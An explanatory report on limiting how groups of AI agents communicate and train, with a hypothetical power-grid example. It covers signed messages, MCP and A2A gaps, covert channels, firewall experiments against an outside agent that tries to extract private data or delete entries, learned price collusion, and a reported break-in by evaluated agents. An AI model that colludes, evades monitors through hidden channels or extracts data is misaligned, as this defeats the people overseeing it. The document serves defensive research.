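# Restricting how AI agents interact and are trained: access limits, containment and isolation in safety-critical domains

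## What are interaction and training protocols, and why would groups of AI agents need them?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Engineers call this software the harness. It turns the model's outputs into actions, such as a database query or a command to a machine, and returns the results to the model as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, classifies a system without this repeating loop as a prompt or a workflow rather than an agent. Each agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

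A multi-agent system is two or more agents that affect each other. They can do this through messages or through a shared environment, so agents that never communicate directly still count if they edit the same files or control the same machinery. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found many agents but few that had been deliberately connected. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Work on restricting groups of agents is therefore somewhat ahead of practice, and much of it relies on simulations and proofs.

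In a hypothetical example, a power-grid operator runs twelve agents: four forecast demand, four plan maintenance, three schedule power flows, and one operates the switches that connect and disconnect lines.

### Rules for talking and rules for learning

An interaction protocol is a set of rules governing which agents may exchange which messages, in what form and under what checks. The grid operator might let a forecasting agent send the schedulers only a region, an hour and a number of megawatts. It might also let only the schedulers send requests to the switching agent, and have separate software reject requests from any other source.

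A training protocol sets whom the agents learn with, what pattern of exchange they learn to follow, and what the training run may access. The operator could train its schedulers alongside simulated forecasters that are sometimes wrong, without giving the training run access to the live grid.

Both interaction and training protocols can be loose or tight. A restrictive protocol forbids everything it does not expressly permit. Free-form communication is at the other extreme and uses messages in ordinary language, with no fixed fields or permitted values. These messages are appealing mainly because they can describe situations that no designer foresaw, but this also makes them hard to check.

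Software outside the agents can enforce an interaction protocol whatever the model outputs, but training only changes what an agent tends to do. The limits on what a training run can access are still as enforceable as any other limit. Instructions in a prompt enforce nothing, and *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) criticizes popular multi-agent toolkits for relying on them. If "agent B reviews agent A's work" exists only as an instruction, agent A can skip the review and call a destructive tool directly.

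The same paper uses the term "governability gap" for the lack of system-level mechanisms that prevent, detect and recover from misbehaviour however well aligned the underlying model is. A governable group, in the sense used here, is one that the people responsible can observe, limit, correct and stop as a group and not only agent by agent. Reid and colleagues name four practices that this puts under strain, and on the grid each becomes a fairly concrete demand:

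- Attribution: after a wrong switching operation, engineers can trace which forecast, plan and schedule led to it.
- Authorisation: if a scheduler starts a helper agent, the helper generally receives only some of the scheduler's permissions.
- Oversight: people in the control room can follow what twelve agents are doing at the pace at which they do it.
- Evaluation: somebody has tested the twelve together, and goes on testing them after deployment.

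Human organisations already do much of this. For example, they keep audit trails and don't let the same person propose and approve a large payment. The analogy is imperfect because AI agents act faster than a supervisor can step in, and copies of one model share its flaws. Four forecasters built on the same model may therefore agree with each other and all be wrong.

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the bank Santander, propose in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* monitoring the whole population of agents, with authority that the institution can revoke. They argue that governing a group can work only if every important action passes through a point where software can block it, the rule for the group is measurable, and detection and response are quicker than the harm. If those conditions fail, they say, an institution should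 narrow or reject the design. The paper offers a research agenda with two simulations, but no evidence yet from a working bank.

### The 2025 proposal

The original suggestion that safety-critical fields should restrict groups of agents in this way is only a few sentences long. It appears in section 3.7.3, "Secure Interaction Protocols", of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The survey notes that it was still unclear how advanced agents would communicate with each other and with other digital systems. Designers might therefore want protocols for both how agents interact and how they are trained, to improve the "security, privacy, and governability" of such systems.

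Hammond and colleagues conceded that this "might not be practical or enforceable for all domains", but wrote that restrictive protocols "may still be appropriate for safety-critical domains", that is, fields in which a failure can kill or injure people, or disable essential services or markets. In these fields, the protocols could support containment, isolation and limits on access to resources, and so reduce the risk of large-scale compromises. Hammond and colleagues also thought that such protocols might be extended to let agents make commitments or reveal information only under agreed conditions.

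This is a modest claim, hedged in nearly every clause. Reid and colleagues don't support it with an experiment or name a particular domain, and "not for all domains" could mean that protocols work nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. Later in the section, they suggest that regulators could write security standards for multi-agent systems in safety-critical domains, which at least identifies a possible enforcer. The grid operator's case is easy because it owns all twelve agents, but Reid and colleagues also describe tiers of deployment in which several organisations, or nobody, set the common rules.

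Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, put the point more strongly. In section 4.4 they write that "restrictive containment protocols remain essential" in autonomous driving, cyber-physical infrastructure (physical plant under computer control, such as a power grid) and financial markets. They assert this in one sentence and do not work through any of the three fields. Their real addition is a list of means:

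- separating the agent that plans from the agent that executes;
- hardware that shields an agent's memory even from a compromised operating system;
- divided networks and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments where an agent can act without reaching outside systems;
- fewer connections between agents during risky operations or after something odd has happened;
- authentication, authorisation and encryption of every request from one agent to another;
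- switches that halt the agents altogether.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues admit two weaknesses. Checking every request does not guarantee protection against covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the designers did not intend as communication. Nobody has shown, either, how to apply these measures efficiently to agents that communicate in free form. The second weakness matters more for the proposal as a whole, because they also regard free-form exchange as essential to the range of tasks that agents can handle. For example, a demand forecast is a number and loses little in a fixed format, but it is harder to record a maintenance crew's remark that a transformer has started to hum.

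### Why checking agents one at a time is not enough

The case for protocols depends on the claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. If they could not, an operator could certify each agent separately and then let them interact freely, without protocols.

The best-known experiment, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), tested in 300 cases whether language models would produce working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, never did so alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded in 2.0% of cases in a single attempt and 3.3% when it worked in stages. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7% of cases. The missing safeguard was a test of the two models in combination.

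That pair gave the largest gain of those they tried. Llama 2 13B with the same partner reached only 4.0%, while another open model, Mistral 7B, reached 24.3% alone and 49.7% in combination. A language model wrote the test questions and another graded the answers. More importantly, a human adversary combined the models on purpose, so although Jones and colleagues showed that separate tests miss what a combination can do, they did not show agents drifting into harm on their own.

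The logic does not need an adversary, though. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces it to three capabilities and one rule, which the grid can illustrate. Suppose lines A and B both feed a district and either can carry the whole load. One maintenance agent can have line A taken out of service and another can do the same for line B. Write a for "A is out", b for "B is out" and f for "the district has no power". The only rule is that a and b together produce f. Let cl(X) stand for everything reachable from a starting set X once all the rules have been applied. Then:

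- cl({a}) = {a}, which is safe;
- cl({b}) = {b}, which is safe;
- cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, which is a blackout.

A rule that no agent may take one line out of service while the other is down would remove the problem. Better maintenance agents would not, because each has done its job correctly. Spera proves that a dependency map cannot represent this kind of failure if each capability in it leads on its own to the next.

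Spera works at a software company, and a provisional patent covers the method, which is reason for some caution about its usefulness. Spera concedes that the mathematics is minimal and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs from public benchmarks included a step that needed several prerequisites at once. That figure shows how common joint dependencies are, but not how often they are dangerous, since booking a trip has the same structure. Computing cl(X) is quick once someone has written down the rules, but it is hard to know every combination the rules should include.

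In a lending example from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin credit files, so estimates for it are more uncertain. Each agent computes a cautious score, roughly the estimated creditworthiness minus λ times the uncertainty, and approves anyone above a threshold. Every agent passes a local check that equal scores receive equal decisions. The group with thin files still gets fewer loans, possibly few enough to break a rule on disparity across the whole portfolio, even though there is no attacker and no messages are exchanged. A single lending agent using this formula would produce the same gap, so the example is better evidence that local checks can miss violations of a collective rule than that interaction makes things worse.

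Even with more testing, an operator cannot always tell whether an agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide, for every agent connected to a general-purpose computer, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. Predicting whether the agent will start the dangerous program requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, and Turing showed that no general method can do this.

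The question becomes decidable if the agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and its running time are all bounded, but removing any one of these bounds makes it undecidable again. Even a decidable question can take far too much computation to answer in practice. For an agent that keeps L entries in view, each a whole number from 0 to B, a tester who can only run the agent may have to examine (B+1)^L + L − 1 different states. Ten entries with a hundred possible values each give about 10^20. These are worst cases, and ordinary agents may be far easier to test. But they suggest a reason for restriction that doesn't depend on distrusting any particular agent, since bounds make a complete check possible in principle.

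### Three sources of trouble

An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes between interactions that an attacker has hacked, accidental failures of coordination, and behaviour that emerges when agents interact at scale. A division like this helps in choosing restrictions, because a measure that works well against one kind of problem may do nothing about another.

**A mistaken agent.** A forecasting agent overlooks a public holiday and predicts 900 megawatts when the right figure is 600. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list six ways a group can fail even when one organisation controls every agent, and most of them begin with unreliability. Errors cascade from agent to agent, or agents conform to each other's mistakes and produce a false consensus. In a small experiment by Hammond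 and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. Its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though newer models may well lose less. Fixed fields, range checks and an independent forecast from a different model all help against such errors, but authentication does not, because the bad forecast really did come from the forecasting agent.

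An agent is **compromised** when an outsider controls it or what it reads. Its messages may be well formed and plausible. The relevant restrictions are authentication, divided networks and least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its current task needs. If a compromised forecasting agent has no route to the switches, it can still do harm by falsifying numbers, but it cannot disconnect a line.

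**Agents can jointly pursue something nobody asked for**, even when no component has broken and no outsider is involved. The three schedulers might learn during training that they can all avoid a penalty by understating spare capacity, with every report inside its permitted range. Aligning each agent with its principal does not rule this out. Hammond and colleagues point to theoretical work in which capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives still produce disastrous outcomes together. The danger is no longer only theoretical, since in July 2026 hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Checks on individual messages are weak against this, so the operator has to look at the group's combined behaviour and restrict which agents can talk to each other and which learn together.

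An inflated forecast might come from an error, an intrusion or a habit that several agents share. These can look identical from the control room, and the operator will often have to act before finding out which it is.

### Isolation and containment

Isolation separates agents from each other and from outside systems before anything goes wrong, while containment limits how far harm spreads once something has. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss both under one heading without distinguishing them, but the difference roughly matches Reid and colleagues' distinction between prevention controls, which act on the path to a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences.

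The grid operator isolates its forecasting agents by never connecting them to the switches. It contains a failure when it cuts off a scheduler that has begun to send strange requests and returns to the last schedule an engineer approved. A divided network can serve both purposes. It keeps agents apart during normal operation, and when an agent is compromised or makes a mistake, it reduces the blast radius, which is everything that agent can reach, directly or through other agents.

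Isolation is a burden even on days when nothing goes wrong, and harm can still spread through the messages it permits. Containment that waits for an alarm works only if a person or system notices the problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that some harmful coordination may be indistinguishable from innocent traffic, even to an observer who sees every message. They argue that high-stakes systems may therefore need fixed limits on permissions, resources and shared state, which bound the worst outcome whether or not anyone detects the coordination. Containment can also begin too late to undo some harm. An operator can revoke a leaked password to prevent further misuse, but can't recover grid plans that someone has already copied.

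## How can the messages between agents be restricted?

Software outside the agents can examine a message before the recipient's model reads it. It can check who sent the message, whether that sender may send this kind of message to this recipient, whether the contents fit an agreed format, and whether they disclose more than the recipient needs. It helps a little to check the sender first, because there is little point in studying the contents of a message from an unknown sender. The software can also record which messages it passed and which it blocked.

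### Proof of the sender's identity

The usual proof is a digital signature. Each agent has a private key for signing messages and a public key that others use to check its signatures. On the grid, a forecasting agent's harness would compute a signature from the private key and the entire message, including the recipient's name, the time and a serial number. The scheduler's harness would then check the signature with the forecaster's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message, and the serial number stops an intruder from resending yesterday's forecast as today's. The private key belongs in the harness, not in the text the model reads, so that the model cannot leak it.

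A valid signature shows only that the sender had the right key. An intruder who controls the forecasting agent can probably get its harness to sign whatever the agent produces.

### Permitted message types

Once the harness knows which agent is sending a message, it can limit what that agent may send and to whom. The twelve grid agents have 12 × 11 = 132 possible one-way links. Suppose the four forecasters may send only forecasts, the four maintenance agents may send only plans, and both groups may send them only to the three schedulers. The schedulers may send only switching requests, and only to the switching agent, which may reply only to confirm or refuse. That leaves 12 + 12 + 3 + 3 = 30 links, each with its own short list of message types.

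Declared message types are much older than language models. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, as the first attempt at a practical language of this kind. Each KQML message has a label for the sender's intention, such as "tell", which is meant to change what the recipient believes, or "achieve", which is meant to change its goals. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later developed a similar language, FIPA-ACL.

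FIPA-ACL has 22 message types. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains that each type has conditions that the sender must meet before sending, and an effect that the sender can expect but not count on. For instance, the sender must believe something before informing another agent of it.

These rules restricted messages less than they appeared to. As *CoordX Types* (2026) points out, one agent cannot check another's mental state, so a recipient could not know whether the sender believed its own message. Both languages also left open which language a message's contents should use. Neither the original KQML paper nor FIPA's specification of message structure defined how to authenticate a message.

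Language models probably made KQML and FIPA-ACL look unnecessary. These languages were built for programs whose designers had agreed on a formal vocabulary beforehand. A language model can usually work out what an unfamiliar request means, so developers could skip the agreement and let agents write ordinary sentences. But they also gave up the declared message type, so a harness cannot easily tell whether a sentence informs, requests, promises or does all three at once.

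Some designers are now tightening the restrictions again. *CoordX Types* describes a language called CBCL that restricts the contents of a message as well as its label. Every CBCL message must belong to a deterministic context-free language, which a simple program can read from left to right and accept or reject without guessing. The program can check whether a message is well formed, but not whether it is true.

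### From agent to tool: the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools such as databases. The program that offers the tools is the server, and the part of the harness that communicates with it is the client. An exchange runs as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for each. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields a message has and what type of value each field takes.
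2. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the fields.
3. The client sends the tool's name and the values to the server.
4. The server checks the values, runs the tool and returns a result.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

A tool's inputs have declared types, but its results can be much looser. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, allows a result to contain text, images, audio or links, and makes an output schema optional. If a server provides a schema, its results must conform to it, but clients only "should" check that they do. A compromised tool can therefore often pass free text to the model in its results, and tool descriptions are also free text.

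Even a tool's inputs are only as restricted as the developer makes them. For a tool that needs no input, the specification recommends a schema that accepts nothing, but it also allows one that accepts any fields. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. It only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. A grid operator would want to turn most of these recommendations into requirements.

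In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, each request now stands alone, with no session connecting it to earlier ones. For requests over the web, the headers also include the method and the tool's name. A gateway can therefore authorise or block a call without opening its contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which suits an operator who wants a checkpoint outside the agents.

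The changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) also tighten logins. Clients may no longer reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another, and if a login response names the server that issued it, they must check the name. Authorisation servers "should" include the name but are not required to.

The Model Context Protocol does not verify a server's identity. *mcp types*, part of the documentation for its Python developer kit, describes a server's stated identity as "self-reported and unverified" and warns developers not to base security decisions on it, so they have to authenticate the server by other means.

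In May 2026, two months before the new version, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) set out gaps to close before anyone relies on MCP in security-critical environments. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists among them poor access controls, poor approval procedures, poor management of credentials over their lifetime, and limited audit logs. The specification at the time stated that the protocol itself could not enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety.

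The July changes deal with only some of this. Akamai, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the question, judged before the release that the new version would remove several older risks, including session hijacking. It also warned that developers would have to build the critical security boundaries entirely themselves.

### From agent to agent: Agent2Agent

MCP treats whatever an agent connects to as a tool, while Agent2Agent (A2A) is for connecting to other agents, which may belong to another company and not reveal how they work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the participants as "independent, potentially opaque" systems.

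An exchange begins with an Agent Card, a file that an agent's owner usually publishes at a standard web address. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the card can give the agent's name, provider and skills, the address and protocol version to use, and the login methods the agent accepts. The client agent reads the card, logs in and sends a message. If the work takes a while, the receiving agent opens a task with an identifier, which the client uses to check progress or collect the result. The message may contain structured data or ordinary prose.

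Version 1.0 is the first stable release of the A2A protocol (Microsoft, 2026). *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists the security changes: a standard way to verify signatures on Agent Cards, support for connections in which both sides prove their identity, and the removal of two outdated login methods. Signatures on cards remain optional, though the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion."

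A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since its publisher signed it, but not that the agent has the skills listed or will use them honestly. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* adds two risks. Attackers can impersonate legitimate agents, and malicious text in an unvalidated card can reach another agent's model. The company sells security products, but both risks follow fairly directly from letting a model read an unknown agent's description of itself.

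Both protocols standardise how messages travel much more than what they may contain, so a grid operator could use either one and still let its agents exchange free text. To restrict the content, the operator would have to write its own schemas and reject free text and any field the schemas do not list.

### A forecast in four numbers

Suppose a forecasting agent currently writes to the schedulers in prose. It tells them that region 3 will need about 900 megawatts at six in the evening, mentions that a maintenance crew near the river has heard a transformer humming, and suggests that they skip the usual reserve check. The operator replaces this with four fields:

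- region, a whole number from 1 to 8;
- hour, a whole number from 0 to 23;
- expected demand, a whole number of megawatts from 0 to 1,500;
- margin of error, a whole number of megawatts from 0 to 200.

The message becomes 3, 18, 900, 50. It no longer includes the advice to skip the reserve check, whether that came from an intruder or the model's own mistake, because no field can hold it. It also leaves out the crew's location, which the schedulers did not need. The time is now 18 instead of "six", so nobody can misread it as six in the morning. If the agent writes 9,000 by mistake, the harness rejects the message.

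But a forecast of 900 still passes every check if the day is a public holiday and the right figure is 600. It is a whole number in the permitted range, and a genuine forecaster signed it. A tighter range may not help. If demand at that hour on an ordinary weekday is 880 megawatts and the operator allows 25% either way, the range becomes 660 to 1,100, so the harness would accept the wrong forecast and reject the correct one. Comparing the figure with an independent forecast is a better check.

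The format also limits hidden communication. There are 8 × 24 × 1,501 × 201 possible messages, or about 58 million, so one message can carry at most 26 bits of information. A 500-character text message takes up 4,000 bits at eight bits per character. If the timetable already fixes the region and hour, the limit falls to about 18 bits, and rounding both megawatt figures to the nearest ten lowers it to about 12. But agents that exchange thousands of messages could still pass on a good deal of hidden information.

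The message format cannot prevent some problems. An agent can flood the schedulers with valid forecasts unless the harness limits how many it can send, and the schedulers can still jointly understate spare capacity.

The operator has also lost the warning about the humming transformer. It could add a field for equipment warnings with a few coded values, but someone has to think of the codes in advance. Or it could let agents send free-form remarks to a human engineer but not to each other, which keeps the information and lets a person judge it.

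### How much an agent discloses

Fixed fields limit disclosure only when the designer already knows which facts the recipient needs. A travel assistant, for example, may have to tell an agency about a food allergy but not about a prescription, and the agency's questions will vary from trip to trip. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tried to restrict such conversations without scripting them.

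They built an assistant with access to a fictional user's calendar, emails, purchases and medical records. It planned a trip by negotiating with an external travel agent, also a language model, which in some runs tried to extract private data, delete calendar entries or sell unnecessary extras. Three filters, which they call firewalls, stood between the assistant and trouble:

- The **input firewall** turns the external agent's free text into structured items such as options, prices and dates, and strips out its sales talk.
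- The **data firewall** stands between the assistant and the user's records. It passes on only what the task needs, often in a more general form, and never sees the conversation with the outsider, so the outsider cannot talk it round.
- The **trajectory firewall** compares each answer that the assistant proposes with a set of rules, and has the answer rewritten if it breaks one.

GPT-4 wrote the rules for the data and trajectory firewalls after reading logs of harmless and malicious conversations. The experiment used four fictional users and ran each attack 40 times, with a language model judging the outcome. The percentage of successful attacks was as follows:

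| Aim of the attack | Plain assistant | With rules in its prompt | With data and trajectory firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain medical data | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Obtain details of previous trips | 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Obtain purchase history | 42 | 32 | 2 |
| Obtain calendar entries | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Obtain an access code | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Delete a calendar entry | 45 | 22 | 0 |

The paper's introduction reports a fall in leakage from 70% to less than 2%, but these figures come from different types of data. The 70% is for medical data, which fell to zero, while the highest remaining leakage is for purchase history, which started at 42%. The improvement is still large, and much larger than the one from rules in the prompt. Zero in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, even if the runs were independent.

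The input firewall, which converts free text into fixed fields, was switched off in these tests, so the results don't measure its effect. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it only against upselling. With rules in its prompt, the assistant accepted an average of 1.35 unnecessary extras per trip. The other two firewalls, with rules drawn from all four users, reduced this to 0.50, and adding the input firewall reduced it to 0.40. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who use the experiment as a case study, write that upselling was "nearly eradicated", which seems too generous for a fall of about 70%.

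The first version of the experiment left out much of what would matter on a grid. It had one assistant and one outsider, so nothing could spread through a group. The outsider was not allowed to lie about prices or hide search results, so the experiment could not test what happens when a number is valid but false. The filters were language models, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might in principle manipulate the input firewall.

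A later version of the paper addresses the last point. It drops the trajectory firewall and adds an ordinary program that checks the converted messages against a closed list of fields. It also extends the tests to 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. In the travel tests with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded about 89% of the time without protection. With the firewalls, they succeeded 6% of the time for users whose conversations had shaped the rules and 9% of the time for new users.

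When attackers asked for private facts that were useful for the task, they still got too much detail in 24% of cases, for example "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved offers that fitted the format but did not suit the user. According to the later version, an outsider can also put invented prices into valid fields, and the firewall may make this worse, since a false offer without sales talk gives the assistant less reason to be suspicious. The same could happen to a scheduler that receives a figure of 900 megawatts with no explanation.

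### Commitments and conditional disclosure

Sometimes the operator wants an agent to disclose a fact later, or only if something else is true. The 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues suggested extending protocols to support this, and cryptographers have had the basic tools for decades.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a value now and reveals it afterwards. Suppose that the grid operator does not want its four forecasters to copy each other. Each one takes its forecast m and a long random number r, and publishes

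c = H(m, r).

Here H is a hash function, a public calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can find two inputs that give the same result. Once all four values of c have arrived, the forecasters reveal m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they produce c. Forecasters therefore can't see each other's numbers in time to copy them, or change their own afterwards. The random number is necessary because there are only 1,501 possible forecasts, so without it an observer could run H on all of them and see which one matched.

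Conditional disclosure reveals information only if a set condition is met. In the simplest arrangement, two companies give their figures to an intermediary they both trust, which releases the figures only if, for example, one company has at least 100 megawatts to spare and the other needs that much. A zero-knowledge proof can do part of this without the intermediary, by letting a company prove that the number in its commitment is at least 100 without revealing the number.

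Both tools work well for numbers but badly for prose. A program can test whether a number is at least 100, but it can't reliably test whether a crew's report "suggests that the transformer is unsafe". A commitment fixes the exact characters of a message but not their meaning, so an agent that commits to a vague sentence can reveal it word for word and still argue about what it promised. A condition on one fact is of little use if the surrounding sentences reveal that fact.

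A commitment, even one that includes numbers, does not guarantee that a forecast is true or that an agent will act as it said it would. A scheduler cannot deny having committed to a plan, but it can still act differently unless separate software blocks any switching request that does not match the plan.

### What to log

An operator who wants to trace a wrong switching operation back to a forecast needs a record of the messages between them. Little of that record is created automatically. *CoordX Types* notes that the older agent languages did not keep messages after they were sent. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol marks its logging feature for removal and points developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. It also documents how to attach a tracing label to each request so engineers can follow one job through several tools.

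The harness should write the log, since a mistaken or compromised agent may give a false account of what it did. Useful entries include the sender, recipient, time and contents of each message, the result of each check, and the messages the harness rejected. A sudden run of rejections may be the first sign of an intruder. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering or deleting an entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering, provided the latest hash is also kept somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

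A complete log of free text puts everything the agents disclosed in one place, including information they should not have shared. Numeric messages are easier to store and much easier to analyse. If four forecasters each send three schedulers a figure for every hour of the day, the log grows by 288 short entries a day, and a simple program can compare them with actual demand. The comparison would show that the 900-megawatt forecast was too high, but only the next morning, after the schedulers had arranged for 300 megawatts that nobody needed.

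## How can training make groups of agents easier to govern?

A message filter cannot stop all three of the grid's schedulers from understating spare capacity. If they learned to do this in training, the operator has to change their training. It can choose which agents train together, how they practise interacting, and which systems the training run can access.

### Who learns with whom

Most research on this question uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. In joint training, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time, adapting to one another. In independent training, each agent learns alone or with partners whose behaviour is fixed. Joint training tends to produce better teamwork, but agents can also learn that they all get more reward by doing something their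 owners would forbid.

Economists studied this risk in simple pricing programs before language models could act as agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, each run by its own learning program. In every round, each seller chose one of 15 prices, and the seller with the lower price sold more. The programs could see the prices from the previous round and had no other way to communicate.

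Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. An entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a after seeing the pair of prices s. With 15 × 15 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, each table has 3,375 entries. After every round the program corrects one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q available next round)

α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts (0.95 in the main experiment). The program sometimes picks a price at random to explore, but less often over time.

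In this market each unit cost 1 to supply. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the first situation towards the second:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A perfect cartel would score 1. The two programs usually scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and about 0.85 in the experiment the researchers examined most closely. With three sellers the score was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. The programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds.

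This took about 850,000 rounds on average. At one price a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, and at one a minute, more than a year and a half, so a real seller would probably have to train its program in a simulation first. A rule about training partners would apply at that stage. There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it, and they couldn't see what the software had learned.

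In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated learning programs that operated batteries, buying and selling stored electricity. The programs saw only past prices and their own profits, but they too reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that this may have happened because the programs explored poorly, settling down before they had tried enough alternatives, rather than because they were very sophisticated. In the simulations, a regulator could improve outcomes by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learned. Either remedy requires a regulator who can find out how private firms train their software.

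Changing agents' partners may also help. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested whether programs that had learned to collude would keep colluding outside training. Collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive, because each program had adapted too closely to the rival it trained with. But when the researchers narrowed the range of strategies the programs could use, collusion persisted outside training. This is a problem for designers of restrictive protocols, because limiting the actions agents can take can apparently make collusion carry over more easily to new partners.

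The same effect makes separately trained agents worse at legitimate teamwork. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues studied Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving limited hints. Agents that had trained together scored close to the maximum, but did far worse with partners from another training run because they had developed private conventions. A grid operator can't easily remove the conventions it dislikes and keep the useful ones, but it could train the schedulers with changing partners and then test them in new combinations.

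None of this helps much if the agents are copies of one model. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level in a similar market, although nobody had trained them together as sellers.

### Training agents to differ

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a broader remedy in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). He argued that very capable AI systems would not inevitably band together against people. Secret collusion depends on every participant keeping to it, which becomes harder as the participants grow more numerous and more varied. Developers can influence both the number of systems and their variety. They can train systems on different data, with different architectures and for different objectives, and reward some for finding faults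 in the work of others.

The grid operator might train one forecaster mainly on weather records and another on meter readings. It could also reward a separate checking agent for each error the agent finds in a schedule, and give it no share of the reward for running the grid smoothly. The checker would then gain nothing by keeping quiet about spare capacity.

The problem with training models alike is that they make similar errors, even without colluding. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common.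 But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

An operator who buys forecasters from four suppliers may therefore get much less diversity than expected. Giving agents different objectives is probably less open to this objection than using different suppliers, because it changes what an agent gains by reporting a fault, but it doesn't help with a fault that no agent can see.

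### Training a weak agent to question a strong one

An operator can also train agents to interact in a particular way. In prover-verifier training, one agent, the prover, makes a claim and supports it, while another, the verifier, learns to decide whether to accept it. The verifier is usually smaller and weaker, so people can more easily understand and trust it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, used this method on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. The verifier was trained on solutions from both. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. However,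 the helpful prover got fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness.

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. Suppose a powerful agent claims that two wiring diagrams show different networks, and the verifier can't rule out that one is the other redrawn. It can test the claim like this:

1. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random.
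2. It redraws the diagram with the labels shuffled and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the diagram that the verifier started from.

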